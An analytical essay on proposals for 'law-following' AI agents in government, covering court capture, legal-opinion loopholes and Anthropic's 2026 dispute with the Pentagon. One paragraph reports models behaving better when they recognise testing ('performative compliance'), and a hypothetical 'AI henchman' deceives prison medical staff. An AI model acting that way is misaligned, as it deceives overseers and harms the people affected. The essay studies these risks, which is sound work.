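O'Keefe and his co-authors define an AI agent as a system that can do anything on a computer as well as a human expert can. A law-following agent serves its principal, the person who gives it instructions, but only within the law. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that seems likely to benefit its principal.

Human officials who break the law risk prosecution or a lawsuit, but neither deters an AI henchman. An earlier online version of the article, also titled *Law-Following AI* (2025), gives the example of an American prison warden who withholds a prisoner's medicine as a punishment. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will usually pay the damages. If an AI system ran the prison and deceived the medical staff into withholding the medicine, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the system is not a person in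 law and the state itself may be immune.

They would therefore impose legal duties on agents directly, without giving them rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds precedents in Spanish investment funds and British authorised unit trusts. Regulators can sanction both and claimants can sue them, although neither is a legal person.

The duties would cover only some laws. O'Keefe and his co-authors care most about constitutional law, the core of criminal law and the basic rules on compensating people for harm, and they leave the full list open. A government agency would have to show that an AI agent follows the law before using it in a high-risk role. Congress could also declare void any official act by an agent that had not passed such a test.

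Proponents of law-following AI expect it to protect the rule of law because AI agents that obeyed every order, unlike human officials, would never refuse to help a would-be dictator. Past takeovers give the idea some support. A law-following agent in charge of Poland's official journal in 2016 might have published the judgments that the government withheld. One that counted the Reichsrat's votes on 23 March 1933 could have rejected those of the Prussian commissioners, relying on the constitutional court's ruling of the previous October. But most of what Hungary's government did after 2010 was legal under domestic law, and law-following agents would have carried it out, probably faster than human officials did.

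### How an agent would judge legality

O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an agent relying on its own reading of the law might reach very unorthodox conclusions and act on them, which could destabilise the legal system. They find it more appealing to have the agent predict how a court would rule, because this ties its decisions to a human authority.

The prediction would need limits. An agent should not treat an order as lawful because someone could bribe the judge, hide the evidence or obtain a presidential pardon. American federal judges already face a similar restriction when they have to predict how a state's highest court would decide a question of state law. It would be improper for them to base that prediction on the deciding judge taking bribes.

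But many rules that bind the executive never come before a court, so there may be no ruling to predict. The US president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the whole executive branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. O'Keefe and his co-authors leave open whether a law-following agent could refuse to accept such an interpretation.

### An order with a legal opinion attached

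Schmitt argued that holding office legally brings a political premium, an advantage that comes from vague laws, the benefit of the doubt and immediate enforcement. An AI agent that follows the law could preserve all three.

Suppose a statute lets the treasury freeze the bank accounts of organisations that "threaten public order", and an AI agent controls the accounts. Three weeks before an election, the minister orders a freeze on the accounts of 200 opposition groups that have organised strikes. The justice ministry's lawyers issue an opinion, binding on every agency, that strikes threaten public order. The groups sue, but the court needs ten weeks to decide.

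If the agent has to accept the ministry's opinion on what a vague legal term means, the government sets the limit on its own power. The agent will still refuse an order that nobody has tried to justify, but a minister with obliging lawyers will rarely give one. The same opinion would bind human officials, though some might delay, resign or talk to a journalist.

Suppose instead that the agent predicts the court's decision. The court has nine judges, and from their past rulings the agent expects six to find the freeze unlawful, so it refuses. The government then passes a statute adding four seats and fills them with supporters. The agent now expects a seven-to-six majority in the government's favour, so it complies.

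The lawful appointment of four judges changed the agent's answer before they had decided any cases, though bribing a judge would not have. Human officials might have waited to see how the enlarged court ruled. If every government office used agents that predict court rulings, capturing a court would affect all of them on the day the new judges were appointed.

Predictions are also uncertain, so someone has to decide how likely illegality must be before an agent refuses an order. If 100 orders each have a 25 per cent chance of being illegal, an agent that refuses only when illegality is more likely than not will carry out all of them, including about 25 illegal ones. An agent that refuses at a 20 per cent risk will block all 100, including about 75 lawful ones. O'Keefe and his co-authors are open to letting agents run some legal risk but do not say how much. A high threshold gives a government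 the same presumption of legality that German officials gave theirs in 1933.

If the agent acts while the groups' court challenge is pending, they lose their money for the whole campaign, because the court rules seven weeks after the election. If it waits for the ruling, they can campaign, but a rule requiring it to wait would also protect a group that really was paying for bombs.

| Rule the agent follows | Court of nine judges | Court enlarged to thirteen |
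|---|---|---|
| Accept the ministry's opinion | Freezes the accounts | Freezes the accounts |
| Predict the court's ruling | Refuses | Freezes the accounts |
| Rely on its own reading | Refuses if it rejects the opinion | Refuses if it rejects the opinion |
| Wait for a ruling | Leaves them open past the election | Leaves them open past the election |

### Unjust laws and changed laws

O'Keefe and his co-authors prefer law to the values of AI developers because, in a republic, elected legislatures make it, people largely agree on where to find it, and courts settle disputes about it. They admit that law's moral legitimacy is imperfect. The earlier version of *Law-Following AI* also warns that AI agents rigorously obeying an autocracy's laws could prevent resistance and report dissidents. Such agents would promote "rule by law", in which rulers use law to control others without being bound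 by it.

In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) place the proposal within the wider field of legal alignment. They define this as designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods, including the methods judges use to interpret unclear texts. One advantage they see is that the standard changes automatically whenever a legislature amends the law. This becomes a weakness when the legislature has been captured. If parliament repeals a limit on detention, every AI agent the police use will start to apply the new rule, and nobody has to persuade or replace an officer.

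They say that a properly aligned system clearly must not obey laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less sure whether it should obey a tax law that harms a minority too weak to change it by voting. If AI systems could choose which laws to follow, the law might no longer apply equally to everyone, and the rule of law could erode. They suggest international human rights as one standard for such cases.

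This is close to Radbruch's view that a statute must give way when its injustice becomes intolerable, and both fail to cover measures that fall short of that threshold individually. Enlarging a court or redrawing electoral districts is far less unjust than slavery, but a government can entrench itself through a series of such measures.

Hernandez Delgado raises the separate question of whether agents should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent trained on the letter may find the easiest loophole. To follow the spirit, it has to judge what the law is for, which brings back the disputes about values that the proposal was meant to avoid. The choice is harder when the law has been captured. If parliament passed the public-order statute to weaken the opposition, an agent that served the statute's purpose would help the government more than one that read it literally. To avoid this,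 the agent would have to look to the purposes of the constitution, which people disagree about most.

Hernandez Delgado also doubts that developers can make any such constraint last. In recent experiments, AI models behaved better when they recognised that researchers were testing them. An agent could therefore pass a legal test and break the law once deployed, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". The suggested remedies include tests that detect whether compliance depends on the setting, and monitoring after deployment. O'Keefe and his co-authors acknowledge that current training methods are unreliable, but Hernandez Delgado points out that they give no technical reason why obedience to law should be easier to instil than good values.

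Some institution would also have to test the agents. Spanish funds and British unit trusts need a licence from a financial regulator, and AI agents in government would need something similar. A government that controlled the licensing body could have it approve only agents that accept the justice ministry's opinions.

AI may also help make the law it follows. Kolt expects agents to be subject to law, to use it through contracts and lawsuits, and to write, interpret and enforce it. In the example, the same underlying model could draft the public-order statute, write the ministry's opinion and freeze the accounts. Its consistency across these stages would be weak evidence that the freeze was lawful. Kolt and colleagues compare this to regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it, and suggest that humans keep the power to make important legal decisions.

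### A core that statutes cannot change

Developers could give AI agents a short list of rules that override later statutes, much as an eternity clause overrides amendments. The list might forbid agents to help cancel a scheduled election or detain a member of parliament without a judge's warrant. It would take effect without anyone going to court.

The main objection to such a list is that voters could not amend it, even for good reasons, and somebody unelected may have written it. A list narrow enough for most people to accept would also not cover the frozen accounts, while a broader rule, such as protecting fair elections, would leave the agent to interpret another vague term. The government could also replace the agent with one that lacks the list.

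### Waiting for a court

An agent could refuse any disputed order until a court has ruled, which would remove the advantage of immediate enforcement. But then anyone could stop the government from acting by filing a lawsuit. The rule would be easier to defend if it applied only to orders whose effects are hard to reverse and judges had to give a provisional ruling within days.

Doing nothing can also favour one side. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues that O'Keefe and his co-authors quote, suggests that military AI systems could stay out of ambiguous constitutional crises and leave them to human soldiers. This is sensible for a system that controls weapons. But if a defeated president disputes the result and the agent that certifies elections stops work until the courts decide, he stays in office. An agent that waits should therefore keep carrying out duties already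 fixed by law, including holding elections on time and handing over power.

### Trusting only independent courts

If AI agents ignored captured courts, a government would gain less by packing a court. But agents would then have to decide which courts are captured. In Poland, an agent would have had to decide in 2016 whether the government could ignore the Constitutional Tribunal, and after 2023 whether Donald Tusk's government could ignore the same tribunal with different members. An international court could decide for the agent, but the European ruling on Poland's disputed judges came more than five years after their appointment, and many countries are outside any such court's jurisdiction.

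O'Keefe and his co-authors also fear that a single judge could change the behaviour of every agent in the country with one ruling. They suggest giving these cases to three judges drawn at random from across the country. This helps only if most judges are independent. Let *p* be the share of judges who side with the government regardless of the law. In a large judiciary, the chance that such judges form a majority of the panel is

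3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

If *p* is 20 per cent, the government controls about 10 per cent of panels, which is half its chance with a single judge. If *p* is 60 per cent, it controls about 65 per cent of panels, so random selection makes matters slightly worse.

### Developers' own tests of legitimacy

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It tells them to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. It suggests asking whether people are gaining power by a process widely recognised as fair, whether courts, elections and a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. It also says that existing laws may fail to prevent a harmful concentration of power, or may change to permit one.

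Unlike law-following alone, such tests could cover a government like Hungary's after 2010. A model that applied them could refuse to freeze the opposition's accounts even if the enlarged court approved. But nobody elected Anthropic to decide which governments are legitimate. O'Keefe and his co-authors prefer law to values partly because AI developers are a small, unrepresentative group. Kolt and his co-authors similarly complain that the rules AI companies write for their models lack sufficient public input or scrutiny.

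The tests can also give the wrong answer. A model asked to help draft the Hungarian amendment that removed President Sulyok could easily have mistaken an attempt to restore the rule of law for an attack on it. If asked to help Orbán in 2011, it could have made the opposite mistake.

Anthropic could reply that it claims only a right to refuse, which any citizen or supplier has. This is a good reply as long as governments can turn to human staff or other companies. But if a few models did most of a state's work, a refusal by one of them would be close to a veto.

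### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic accepted most military uses but wanted to keep exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can cut a company off from defence work.

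The department said it had no intention of using Claude for either purpose. It objected that a private company should not decide what the armed forces may do within the law. Congress and the courts set the limits on military power, and officials answer to an elected president. A commander also needs to know that a system will not become unavailable during an operation because its supplier disapproves.

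Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the law had not kept up with the technology. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. He also argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. A law-following agent would not have resolved the disagreement over surveillance, because buying such records may be legal.

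The word "lawful" also does not set a limit independent of the government, because the department's own lawyers decide what it covers until a court rules. Surveillance programmes are often secret, so few people know enough to sue. That supports Anthropic's wish for limits in the contract, but it does not show that a company should choose them. Congress could settle the question itself by restricting data purchases.

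Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the sanctions later that month, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She noted that the department was free to stop using Claude. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different statute, while it considered the case. Both rulings were provisional, and neither addressed whether Anthropic's exceptions were wise.

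The department found another supplier without waiting for the courts. On the evening of 27 February, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide its models for classified work. The contract allowed the department to use the models for all lawful purposes and relied partly on existing law to limit surveillance and autonomous weapons.
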